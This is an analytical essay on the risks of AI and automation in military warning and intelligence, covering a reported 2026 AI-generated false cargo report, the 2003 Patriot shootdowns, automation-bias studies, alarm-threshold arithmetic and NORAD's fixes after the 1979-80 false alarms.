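A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text based on the text so far. Nothing in that step checks whether the sentence is true. Developers reduce false statements by training models to admit uncertainty and by connecting them to documents, and newer models make fewer of them. The remaining errors are hard to spot because a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin observe in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that AI errors are now often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures.

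In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an error of this sort apparently brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship. CNN published the story on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Ynetnews' retelling, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied. Using public information and secret intercepted signals, the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

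The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, and sent it out. The report circulated widely in the military, and commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation.

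The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers would probably have questioned a chatbot's answer pasted into an email, but in the standard format it looked like the work of a professional analyst who had weighed the sources. Shanahan had warned a few months earlier that AI-written text could pass unlabelled into assessments that leaders rely on, and this seems to be an example.

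CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the incident, so readers cannot tell how much each of them saw or whether any had a reason to discredit the Pentagon's push for AI. Outlets around the world repeated the story, but the repetition adds no independent evidence. Some retellings also changed details. The headline of TechRadar's *It almost started a war*, for example, changed components to nuclear arms on board.

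The accounts differ on who combined the public and secret material, which affects who is accountable. Ynetnews and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describe a chatbot that combined it itself, which would mean that someone had connected the tool to secret databases and shared responsibility for what it did with them. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot both kinds of material and so chose the evidence. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. If it was commercial and the analyst typed in secret intercepts, there was a security breach as well as a false alarm.

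Nobody has said publicly what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, so it is impossible to tell whether the chatbot invented a cargo, misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest, or combined unrelated records. Most coverage calls the error a hallucination, which best fits an invented cargo. According to TechRadar, there is also no information about which checks the report went through or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

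The most important missing detail is why officials looked again. If commanders always review the underlying intelligence before a boarding, a safeguard worked, though very late, but there may have been no safeguard if one officer happened to be curious.

The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN and that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, an unnamed defence official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operations, but said the department was committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

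That assurance is hard to reconcile with officials' statements to CNN that no single set of rules governs how anyone must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. Different parts of the military use different tools under different instructions. Use is growing quickly. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a strategy to give about three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models, and the department later said that more than 1.3 million had used its GenAI.mil service. One of CNN's sources said the ship was not an isolated case. That is easy to believe with so many users, but no one has published a count of such cases.

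The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. The boarding never happened, and China might have responded only with a protest. Armed Americans boarding a Chinese ship over nonexistent cargo would still have been a serious incident.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Officials in the ship's case had time to look again, but air-defence crews often don't. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Patriot was highly automated but did not use a learned model. Its software classified objects by written criteria such as speed and flight path. It misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic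 missile.

A second safeguard, the identification friend or foe system, should have caught the error. Military aircraft use it to answer coded radio queries from their own side. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's tracking and this identification system. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units' established practice of using the automated settings by default made it worse.

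The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on identifying false alarms. It also found that, if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew had to decide without that hindsight, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile. Twelve years earlier, 28 soldiers had died at Dhahran because a Patriot battery did not engage one.

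If the display shows an incoming missile, the friendly aircraft does not answer the query, and the crew has been trained to fire quickly, then firing is what the organisation prepared them to do. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, does not fit this case well because it implies that the crew had a better basis for deciding. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction, writing that when procedures call for staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision higher up, and retraining the operators would not remove it.

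### What the experiments measured

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly obscured and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture.

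After each answer, participants usually received advice and could change their minds. The advice came from either a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm", which had supposedly either been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested and trained. The researchers also randomly varied whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants got no advice, as a control.

When participants got advice, they changed their answers 23 percent of the time. How likely they were to switch after AI advice depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured by familiarity with the subject, factual knowledge and practical experience. The table gives the estimated probability of switching, in percent, at three levels of background: the lowest, the one at which switching was most likely, and the highest.

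| Measure of AI background | Least | Peak | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19 | 29 | 22 |
| Knowledge | 22 | 25 | 16 |
| Experience | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| Combined | 20 | 25 | 16 |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the hump as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and experts come closest to the right level of trust. If so, a short introductory course could make a warning crew worse at handling AI advice.

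The evidence for that reading is weaker than it looks, because people can switch answers without being biased. The advice was right about half the time, and switching to a right answer is a good decision. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice. Those who got every practice round right switched on AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right, which seems reasonable. There is also little data at the top of the knowledge scale, as only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

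A follow-up study came closer to measuring bias directly. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the original sample aged 25 or younger. They looked only at the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. In a statistical model limited to trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

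Even these figures probably understate how often people gave up a correct answer, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. It only confirms the answer of someone who was already wrong. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, and the public got 52 percent. If their first answers in the real rounds were about as accurate, the cadets abandoned a correct answer roughly a tenth of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the public did so about a third of the time.

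Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, and conclude that distrust of algorithms was more common than excessive trust. That figure seems to be an artefact of how rounds were counted. It is based on 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets got any AI advice (44 percent of 1,180 is 519), so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as rejecting correct advice.

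The comparison between cadets and the public looks more reliable, but the reason for the gap is unclear. The researchers suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain it. However, neither background in AI nor practice accuracy predicted errors once they controlled for which group a person belonged to. They also surveyed the public in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets three years later. The cadets were volunteers, and 45 percent of those invited took part.

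Another result is more worrying than Kahn and colleagues suggest. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when testing was described as still under way. These descriptions had nothing to do with whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding sensibly to a worthless label, although the researchers interpret the difference as a sign of well-judged trust. A conscientious officer would respond the same way to a badly calibrated confidence score.

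Neither experiment used a real AI model or gave people weeks to learn how reliable their adviser was, and wrong answers had no consequences for anyone. The experiments also tested one form of automation bias, acting on bad advice, but not the other, failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. In a warning system, the second form can mean a missed attack.

### Whether a human check catches the error

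People have caught serious false alarms, including those of 1979 and 1980, the one Petrov faced, and the report about the Chinese ship. In the American cases, they had evidence that had not passed through the faulty part of the system, such as direct sensor data or the original intelligence. A person who sees only the output can do little except judge whether it seems plausible, and a language model's errors usually seem plausible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* covers the strike on a school at Minab in Iran, in which the military missed a note containing contrary evidence.

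Time and workload matter too. Intelligence veterans told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who grew up with the tools may trust them too readily. The cadets are some evidence against the worry about younger analysts, since they are young, know more about AI than their peers and made fewer errors, but they were not under pressure to publish quickly.

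More accurate models can make human review less effective. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A better model can still be safer overall. Suppose one model errs in 10 percent of cases and an alert reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, so 2 percent of cases end in an uncaught error. If a better model errs in 1 percent of cases and its complacent reviewer catches only 20 percent of the errors, that figure falls to 0.8 percent, but almost all the safety now comes from the model. A commander who counts this reviewer as a second layer of protection overestimates how much protection the reviewer adds.

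The case for AI starts with how badly people identify targets without it. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet after misidentifying it as an anti-ship missile. According to the investigation described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the officer in charge of the watch did not order a halt for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. In Kahn and colleagues' account of the *Vincennes*, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as an airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. Ding's explanation is that the display made it hard to see whether the aircraft was climbing, which suggests that the crew misread the system rather than distrusted it. In both accounts, the ship's computer had better information than the crew acted on when they fired.

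AI might also give people more time to check. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than two thousand. That saves a lot of time and staff, but it doesn't show that Maven misidentifies fewer targets. A command could use the saved time to check each target or to strike more of them. In the war with Iran, Central Command reportedly used Maven to help attack thousands of targets in a short period.

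Direct evidence on accuracy is limited. When Horowitz and Kahn's least confident participants switched answers after receiving AI advice, those with little background in AI went from wrong to right, rather than the reverse, only about half the time. For those with the most background, the figure was nearly 70 percent. AI advice can help people who know how to judge it, at least with pictures of aircraft. Showing that it reduces misidentification in operational use would require comparing wrong identifications with and without AI, on the same kinds of target and under the same time pressure.

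## Setting an alarm threshold and proving that it holds

No sensor, model or crew is right every time, so somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer real threats. They do this by setting a threshold, the amount of evidence needed to raise an alarm. The American warning satellites of 1980 compared each hot spot with previously observed infrared signatures of Soviet missiles. Requiring a close match could cause the system to miss an unusual missile, but accepting a loose one would overwhelm the crews with false alarms from fires and reflections. Hart and Goldwater called the balance "a continuing problem". The same problem arises with a learned model, where the threshold applies to the model's score instead of the closeness of a match.

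### The threshold rule and who sets it

Let p be the probability that a threat is real, given everything known at the time. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. The alarm is the better choice when the second is larger, which means when

p / (1 − p) > F / M.

The left side is the odds that the threat is real. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should raise the alarm whenever the probability of a real threat is above 1 in 1,001. If the two are equally harmful, it should raise the alarm only if the threat is more likely than not to be real.

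F and M depend on what people will do when they hear the alarm, so one system needs several thresholds. Starting a bomber's engines does little harm and the crew can switch them off again, so the senators called that step prudent even though the warning was false. If the response is to launch missiles, F is a nuclear war begun by mistake. If much of the force would survive an attack, M is smaller than Cold War planners assumed. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survive, and argues that a president should be able to order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proves false. Such an order would reduce both F and M.

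Engineers can estimate p, at least roughly, but F and M are judgements about what matters, which data cannot settle. In practice, the choice often falls to someone who never expected to make it. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an intelligence analyst who must decide when to warn, relying partly on a perception of what the principal decision maker would prefer. The analyst is therefore setting the ratio between F and M by guessing at someone else's preferences. At SAC, the threshold was set by the duty officer's instructions. Until June 1980, these required the officer to alert the bomber crews on any indication of attack, which amounts to setting F close to zero. After the false alarms that month, SAC raised the threshold, and under most conditions the officer had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting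 the crews.

With a learned model, the choice can go unnoticed. Many classifiers pick whichever label scores above 50 percent unless someone changes the setting, and that default gives false alarms and misses equal weight. A commander who accepts the software as delivered has chosen that weighting, even though hardly any commander would want it for incoming missiles.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

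The base rate is how often the threat occurs, regardless of whether an alarm sounds. When it is very low, most alarms are false even if the system is excellent.

Hart and Goldwater's report has unusually good figures to show this. In the 18 months to 30 June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, the lowest level of call. Each followed a real sensor detection or a change in the sensors' setup. They held another 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Four events, none of them an attack, led to a threat assessment conference, the next level up. Three were the falling rocket body, the test data of November 1979 and the faulty chip of June 1980. The fourth was a Soviet training exercise on 15 March 1980, in which one of four submarine missiles launched from the Kuril Islands produced an unusual "threat fan", the area in which it might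 land.

The example below takes its first number from that record and assumes the rest.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless events a year | 2,470 | 3,703 routine conferences in 1.5 years |
| Harmless events that cause a false alarm | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| Real attacks that cause an alarm | 99% | Assumed |
| Chance of an attack in a given year | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed |

The system would raise 2,470 / 10,000 = 0.247 false alarms a year, or about one every four years. It would raise 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 true alarms a year. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.247), or about 0.4 percent, even though the system detects 99 percent of attacks and almost never mistakes a harmless event for an attack.

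Overall accuracy hides this, because software that never raised an alarm would be right about more than 99.99 percent of events. Falcone and colleagues point out that operators who watch a system correctly report "no attack" day after day come to overestimate its reliability.

The assumed false-alarm rate is, if anything, too low. Four of the 3,850 events in the real record, about one in 960, reached a threat assessment conference, which is ten times the assumed rate. But only one of the four, the rocket body, came from a sensor error about a harmless object, and one case is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

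Under the threshold rule, odds of 1 to 249 are still enough to justify starting the bombers' engines if losing the bombers would be more than 249 times as bad as a needless start, which it surely would be. The same odds are far too low to justify a launch.

Tightening the threshold makes an alarm more believable, but the system misses more attacks. To estimate how many more, we can assume that the scores for harmless events and real attacks follow bell curves of the same width, with centres about six standard deviations apart. That spacing reproduces the example above, which is the second row here.

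| False alarms per 10,000 harmless events | Time between false alarms | Attacks missed | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 months | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 4 years | 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 40 years | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 400 years | 9.8% | 27% |

Even if a system gave only one false alarm every 400 years, most of its alarms would be false, and it would miss one attack in ten.

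The base rate can also change suddenly. Suppose a crisis raises the chance of attack in a single week to 1 percent, again an assumed figure. The sensors would encounter about 48 harmless events that week and produce an average of 0.0048 false alarms and 0.0099 true ones. An alarm from the same equipment would now be real about two times in three.

It is therefore reasonable for a crew to consider political tension, but the warning then depends on intelligence that may be wrong. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair on how NORAD handled this. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. A tense week plus one false alarm could therefore have convinced NORAD that an attack was under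 way. Under such a rule, a mistaken intelligence report like the one that nearly led to the boarding of the Chinese ship could count as one of the two sources. Blair also found that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would have treated an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack.

### How much a second sensor adds

The system could instead require a second sensor to confirm each alarm. If that sensor confirms 99 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the first sensor's false alarms, confirmed false alarms fall to 0.00247 a year, or about one every 400 years. Confirmed real alarms barely change, at 0.00098 a year. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises from 0.4 percent to about 28 percent, while the chance of missing an attack rises from 1 percent to 2 percent. Tightening a single sensor's threshold enough to get the same benefit would miss nearly 10 percent of attacks.

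Astronomers rely on the same effect. *SNEWS* describes a network that combines several detectors to give early warning of exploding stars. Its designers chose one false alarm per century as the acceptable rate. They assume that each detector raises a false alarm about once a week, and they count only alarms within ten seconds of each other. At those rates, two detectors would agree by chance about once every 600 years.

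All of this assumes that the two sensors make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 10 percent of false alarms have a cause that triggers both sensors. The second sensor then confirms all of those and 1 percent of the rest, or 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.9 percent of false alarms. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real drops from 28 percent to about 3.5 percent.

A better second sensor would hardly help. Even if it never made an independent mistake, the figure would be only 3.8 percent, because the shared causes would remain. A second sensor can cut false alarms by at most a factor of one divided by the shared fraction, which is ten here. Anyone auditing a two-sensor system should therefore spend most of the effort looking for what the sensors have in common, such as a communications link or an AI model that interprets both. The astronomers were also checking for correlated alarms.

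Commanders can also act if either sensor signals an attack. With two equally good independent sensors, this cuts missed attacks from 1 percent to 0.01 percent but doubles the false alarms. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) recounts a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which a frightened state brings extra, less reliable warning systems into use. The state then misses fewer attacks but receives more false warnings at the moment when they are most dangerous.

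### What a clean record can prove

A contractor who promises fewer than one false alarm in ten years ought to be able to show it. The arithmetic is discouraging. If false alarms arrive at random, at an average of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting e^(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT = 3.00, so

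upper bound on r ≈ 3 / T.

Showing that the false alarm rate is below one in ten years requires running the system for 30 years without a false alarm. If one occurs during the test, the test has to last about 47 years. Ten years without a false alarm is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the system in the worked example, which averages one every four years, would have about an 8 percent chance of achieving that.

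Counting events instead of years helps somewhat. Showing a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 harmless events with no alarm, or about 12 years at the 1980 pace. Showing that a system misses fewer than 1 percent of threats takes about 300 real threats with none missed. An air-defence command that responds to 200 aircraft a year could reach that number in 18 months, but a nuclear warning system will hopefully never encounter a real threat.

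Running 30 copies of the system for one year can shorten the test for parts that wear out separately, but not for software, because identical copies contain identical faults. Thirty new Patriot batteries that each restarted their computers every morning would all have passed despite sharing the same fault.

### Retraining and simulation

Retraining a learned model restarts the count because, unlike correcting one written rule, it can change how the model handles any event, including those the old version got right. If a developer retrains every three months, each version is in service for at most a quarter of a year. Even if a version raises no false alarms in that time, the lowest upper bound its own record can support is 3 / 0.25 = 12 false alarms a year.

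Operators can recover some of the lost evidence by storing sensor data and running each new version on it. Ten years of records at the 1980 pace would hold about 24,700 harmless events, and a version that raised no alarm on any of them would have a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 8,200. This bound holds only if the developer did not train on those records or repeatedly adjust the model until it passed. A replay tests only the model, so it would not have caught the faulty chip of June 1980.

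Even if a system is never retrained, a new enemy missile or a new satellite can make the old evidence about it out of date.

Simulation can supply thousands of attacks, in any season and from any direction, which history hasn't. It is very good at finding faults, since a single simulated failure is enough to show that something is wrong. It can also test the crew. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends trials in which operators are tired, distracted or under pressure, and testing models on data that match the conditions of their use. It also reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, which gives the proposal some urgency if that is right.

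Repeated success in simulation is much weaker evidence, because simulations cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Falcone and colleagues note that simulated attacks depend on intelligence about an enemy's missiles, and that a model trained heavily on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. If the same intelligence shapes both the training data and the test, the model will pass the test despite the error.

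Even rare events that the simulator leaves out can cause more false alarms than all the events it covers. Suppose the model never errs on the kinds of events in the simulator, but one real event in 1,000 is unlike any of them, and the model raises a false alarm on half of those. It would still produce about 1.2 false alarms a year, five times the rate in the worked example. Only operating experience can show how common such events are, so the 3 / T limit applies again.

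### Estimating a disaster that has not happened

Near misses can partly make up for disasters being too rare to measure directly. A disaster usually takes several steps, and the early ones happen often enough to count. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman gives the example of the Concorde, which had no fatal crashes before July 2000 and so looked like the safest airliner in the world. But its tyres failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash began with the same two steps. An analyst could have seen the danger in advance by multiplying the known rates by estimates for the later steps, fire and loss of the aircraft.

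Barrett and colleagues modeled inadvertent nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia launches missiles because it wrongly believes it is under attack. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. A false alarm leads to war only if it passes through each level of conference call and reaches a leader, who then decides to launch. Each step has a rate or a probability, and they ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each value from a plausible range.

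In the model, a low-level alarm during a crisis becomes dangerous if nobody resolves it before the leader must decide. If alarms take y minutes to resolve on average and the leader has w minutes to decide, the chance of this happening is e^(−w/y). For the United States in a crisis, the model's most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. Its most likely value for w is about 20 minutes if the missiles seem to come from Russia, which gives a chance of about 0.3 percent, and just over 3 minutes if they seem to come from a submarine, which gives about 40 percent.

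The estimated annual chance of inadvertent war had a mean of 2 percent and a median of 0.9 percent. The middle 90 percent of results ran from 0.02 to 7 percent. Assuming that leaders would never launch outside a crisis lowered the median to 0.3 percent.

The weakest input is the estimate for the last step, the leader's decision whether to launch. According to the paper's *Appendix and Supplement*, the probability of launching in quiet times is based on one case, in which Russia's warning system detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 and Russia did not launch. From that case, the formula gives an average launch probability of one third. It is hard to believe that a leader in peacetime would start a nuclear war in response to one false warning in three. For a crisis there was no case, so the researchers allowed any value from 0 to 1, which averages one half.

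Even the 1995 case is disputed. Russia Matters reports that Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, and others think its danger has been seriously exaggerated. But dropping the case would make the estimate worse. The formula would rely only on the pure guess, and the average launch probability in quiet times would rise from one third to one half.

The model also uses the number of past threat assessment conferences that didn't reach the president to estimate how likely a new one is to do so. Fewer false alarms mean fewer such conferences, which raises the estimated probability and cancels part of the benefit. If a command halved its false alarms, its estimated risk would fall by less than half, even though nothing about the improvement justifies the higher probability.

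The researchers acknowledge several other weaknesses. They treat Russian warning systems as equivalent to American ones, assume that most of the inputs vary independently, and use false-alarm counts from 1977 to 1983. They also tested their result against 37 years without an inadvertent war, which give an upper bound of about 8 percent a year. Their mean is well below that bound, but almost any estimate would be. The top of their range does look too high, because at 7 percent a year the chance of getting through those 37 years without such a war would have been only about 7 percent.

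Barrett and colleagues' mean of 2 percent for inadvertent war alone is hard to reconcile with other estimates of the risk of nuclear war. Hellman puts the risk from all causes at around 1 percent a year, and Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* puts it at about 0.38 percent for those two countries. These estimates don't settle the matter, since *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* describes such assessments as based largely on intuition and ranging from zero to certainty.

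The model is more useful for comparing remedies, because many of the doubtful inputs affect both sides of a comparison. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median estimate would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent, mainly because leaders would have longer to decide. The National Academies likewise concluded that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones. Better absolute figures would require newer counts of false alarms, and Barrett and colleagues found that NORAD had released none since the mid-1980s.

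## Designing the system to fail safely

No test can show that a warning system will never fail, so its designers have to decide what happens when it does. Fail-safe design makes a fault lead to the least harmful state available. On a railway, a broken signal should show red, because a stopped train is safe. A missile-warning system has no comparable safe state, because a fault that raises an alarm may lead leaders to respond to an attack that doesn't exist, and a fault that silences the system may cause them to miss a real one.

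### Shutting down, carrying on, or admitting doubt

When the crew or the software detects a fault, an early-warning system can shut down, continue in a reduced mode, or keep reporting but mark its data as doubtful.

Shutting down works well if a restart clears the fault quickly and the crew can choose when to do it. A restart of 60 to 90 seconds would have fixed the Patriot battery at Dhahran. An unplanned shutdown of a missile-warning radar is far more dangerous, because an attacker would want to disable the radar before striking. Blair found that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would have treated an unexplained outage as a sign of attack, so a system could have caused a false alarm by switching itself off to avoid one.

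A reduced mode might mean relying on radar while a satellite is out of service, or on older software while engineers repair an AI model. This preserves some warning, but the crew must know that the system misses more threats or raises more false alarms than usual. The battery at Dhahran had in effect been in a reduced mode for days, apparently without its crew knowing.

Marking data as doubtful is usually the best choice because the people who receive the data learn what has gone wrong. But they also need a procedure for responding. Without one, an officer who reads "missile count unreliable" will have to guess what to do, and in a tense week may assume the worst. A useful procedure would name another source to check and limit what anyone may do before checking it. Officers will also stop noticing a mark that appears every day, and an enemy who can trigger the mark could use it to hide a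 real attack.

### NORAD's repairs after June 1980

NORAD's line-check messages showed the other command posts that the line was working. As long as the messages kept arriving, an empty screen meant that no attack had been detected. The faulty chip made these same messages a source of false alarms. Hart and Goldwater, and GAO, describe what NORAD and SAC changed afterwards.

NORAD replaced the blank attack reports with messages in a different format that reported only the state of the line. This was probably the best of the repairs, because a faulty chip is very unlikely to turn a message with no field for missiles into a false report of an attack.

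Engineers also added two kinds of error check. One is a parity bit, which records whether a group of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Changing a 0 to a 2 flips one bit, which makes the count odd, so the receiver can reject the message. But a change from 0 to 6 or 9 flips two bits and leaves the count even, so parity on each digit would have missed the 6 missiles on the Pentagon's screen on 6 June and the 9,000 at the alternate command post on 28 May.

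The other method, a cyclic redundancy check, is stronger. The sender treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using simplified arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division, and a different remainder means the message changed on the way. With a well-chosen divisor, the check catches every error of one or two bits in a message of ordinary length, and nearly all larger errors.

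The sender has to calculate the remainder from the output of the computer that analysed the sensor data. If the equipment with the faulty chip had calculated it after the chip inserted its 2s, the false report would have arrived with a valid check. NORAD's new programs met this requirement by tracing each message throughout its preparation.

The NORAD command post also got a display of the messages it was sending to the other command posts, and monitors that sounded an alarm whenever an active missile warning went out. Such a display can't reveal an error if it copies the message before the message reaches the faulty part, which is roughly why NORAD's own screen had looked normal in June. NORAD's commander now also had to release every outgoing warning. This could stop false warnings, but it could just as easily delay a real one.

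The separate test centre began work in September 1980. According to the senators, the approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, which suggests the earlier refusal to pay for a separate machine was a matter of priorities. But staff cannot use a test centre to find a fault that exists only in the live equipment, and the centre does not help if they hold a drill on the live system, as happened before Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018.

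The table shows whether each of the main changes would have prevented or exposed the errors behind the three false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

| Change | Falling rocket body, October 1979 | Test data, November 1979 | Faulty chip, June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test centre | No | Yes | No |
| New format for line checks | No | No | Yes |
| End-to-end message check | No | No, the false data would have passed | Yes |
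| Display of outgoing messages | No | No, NORAD's screens already showed the attack | Yes |
| SAC compares NORAD's data with direct sensor data | Probably, since the satellites had no launch to detect | Yes | Yes |

Only the comparison with direct sensor data helps in all three cases, and it was the easiest change to make, since SAC only had to rewrite its duty officer's instructions. But SAC received direct data only from the infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which detected missiles launched from submarines. The radars that would confirm an attack by intercontinental missiles sent their data only to NORAD, so SAC still had to rely on NORAD's computers for that confirmation.

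Backups were also a weak point. The communications segment, which GAO called the most critical part of the system, had one computer handling live data and another on standby. The standby could take over if the first broke down, but a software error they shared would have stopped both. They also shared the mountain's electricity, and in 1981 GAO was still asking for an uninterruptible power supply.

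A backup with different hardware and software avoids many shared faults, but it is a second system to maintain, and somebody has to decide which system to believe when the two disagree. For AI, Higgins (2025) recommends in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* several algorithms trained on different data, and warning systems that still work if the AI fails. Different training data will not help much if the datasets all come from simulations based on the same intelligence. A system that works without AI is a better safeguard, but its crews need regular practice with the AI switched off.

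### Two sensors and one verdict

Dual phenomenology protects against a fault or deception that affects only one kind of sensor. Hays did not find the term in any unclassified government document, but Hart and Goldwater's published report uses it. In October 1980 they wrote that the two-sensor design had been a critical feature of the warning system "for many years". That fits Hays's account of the Pentagon's guidance if the sensors had worked this way long before the false alarms and the Pentagon only afterward told officers to wait for both.

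Waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm an attack takes time. According to the senators, satellites detect a launch first, the coastal radars pick up submarine missiles within minutes, and the northern radars detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. By then, missiles from submarines could have destroyed many of the ground sensors and command posts. If commanders still required two kinds of sensor after losing the radars, they could never confirm a real attack, so they need a rule for what to do when only one kind remains.

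The rule also works less well for cruise missiles and bombers. They give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so satellites may not provide the second confirmation.

China has built the satellites and radars that the rule requires, but the Jamestown Foundation's April 2026 analysis concludes that China probably does not apply it. Much of the evidence concerns data fusion, in which software combines measurements from several sensors into one result. Researchers linked to the Chinese military have published designs that use machine learning to fuse sensor data on ballistic missiles. Fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, but an officer who sees only the combined result may not know whether the radar and the satellite each detected a missile.

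The analysis also describes China's emphasis on speed. A 2020 Chinese military textbook stresses rapid response and hardly mentions false alarms. A military university praised a research director for removing security measures that slowed command and control. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that their authors worried mainly about missed threats. Chinese researchers mostly propose technical remedies for false alarms, such as combining several scans before declaring a detection or identifying what confuses infrared satellites.

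Some Chinese experts take the danger seriously. One argued against automated retaliation in a military newspaper in 2021, citing the false alarms of 1980 and 1983. Jamestown's analysts think China is unlikely to adopt such a system. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that putting nuclear forces on higher alert would make false alarms more likely.

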